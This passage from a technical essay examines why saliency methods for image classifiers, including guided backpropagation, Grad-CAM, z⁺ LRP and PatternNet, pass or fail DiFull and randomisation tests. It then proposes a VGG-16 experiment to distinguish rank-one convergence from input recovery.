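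The backward methods, including guided backpropagation, passed DiFull almost perfectly because no relevance can flow back along missing connections. Grad-CAM often failed because it averages the gradient over all positions, so it marks both objects of the repeated class. Yet Grad-CAM passed the weight-randomisation test, while guided backpropagation failed it. DiFull therefore detects relevance assigned where the input cannot affect the output, but provides little evidence about whether a map depends on the class. Rao and colleagues describe passing DiFull as necessary but not sufficient.

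They also made the z⁺ rule fail by adding a linear layer that leaves the network's output unchanged but contains two extra neurons. Both neurons sum the activations from the disconnected cells, one with a positive sign and one with a negative sign, so they cancel in the next layer. Suppose a neuron in that next layer receives 5 from its own cell and 95 and −95 from the extra neurons. Its activation is still 5, but the z⁺ rule ignores the −95 and sends 95% of the relevance to cells that have no influence. Discarding the negative contribution in one layer is enough to cause this failure, so it doesn't require depth or convergence.

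### An experiment that could separate them

Rank-one convergence and input recovery can each occur without the other. The random chains of Sixt and colleagues converged to rank one although they contained no input to recover. Guided backpropagation recovers the input in a network with one wide hidden layer, which has no long chain. How much each effect contributes to the maps of a trained network remains unclear.

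No published experiment seems to tell the explanations apart. Zimmermann and Loho came close by gradually changing one network's backward pass from the signed gradient to a fully non-negative product, but they measured localisation and robustness, not CSC or alignment with the input.

A suitable experiment would keep one trained VGG-16 and one set of photographs fixed and change only the backward rule. At every layer it would measure CSC and the cosine between the relevance and that layer's activations (at the pixels, the input itself). The two explanations predict different results:

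| Backward rule | Rank-one convergence | Input recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Low CSC | Low alignment |
| Guided backpropagation | No prediction | CSC rises together with alignment |
| Positive weights only, with forward masks | CSC near 1 at any level of alignment | CSC rises together with alignment |
| Positive weights only, without masks or switches | CSC near 1 | Low CSC, because the rule has no access to the input |
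| PatternNet | CSC near 1 | CSC does not depend on whitening |
| PatternNet with patterns for whitened, centred inputs | CSC falls to about the gradient's level | CSC does not depend on whitening |

The fourth rule is the most informative because it keeps the non-negative matrices but removes all information about the photograph. Instead of using the switches, it would divide relevance equally within each pooling window. The two PatternNet rules have the same masks and differ only in the covariance matrix used to compute the patterns, so comparing them tests whether shared signal directions cause the convergence.

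The order in which the two measures rise also matters. If CSC reaches 0.99 at a layer where alignment is still low, alignment can't be why the maps agree.

One could test whether activation size matters by adding the ordinary z⁺ rule to the comparison and randomising the late layers. The third rule in the table uses only whether a neuron is active, while the z⁺ rule also uses how strongly it is active. If only the z⁺ maps stay similar after randomisation, activation size helps keep them similar.

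The measures also need a baseline, because two unrelated vectors whose entries are absolute values of Gaussian numbers already have a cosine of 0.64. The experiment should subtract the mean before computing alignment and compare the result with the alignment to other photographs. It should also compute CSC at each position and over the whole layer, since relevance can converge at every position and still differ in where it is strongest.

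A gradual version would multiply the negative weights in the backward pass by a factor β between 0 and 1. At β = 0 only the positive weights remain, and at β = 1 the rule is the gradient. With α = 1 and 512 contributions per neuron, convergence should end at about β = 0.9, according to the earlier estimate for scaled random matrices. If CSC in the trained network fell at a β well below 0.9, the estimate would be leaving out an important factor, such as inactive neurons or the dependence between trained weights.
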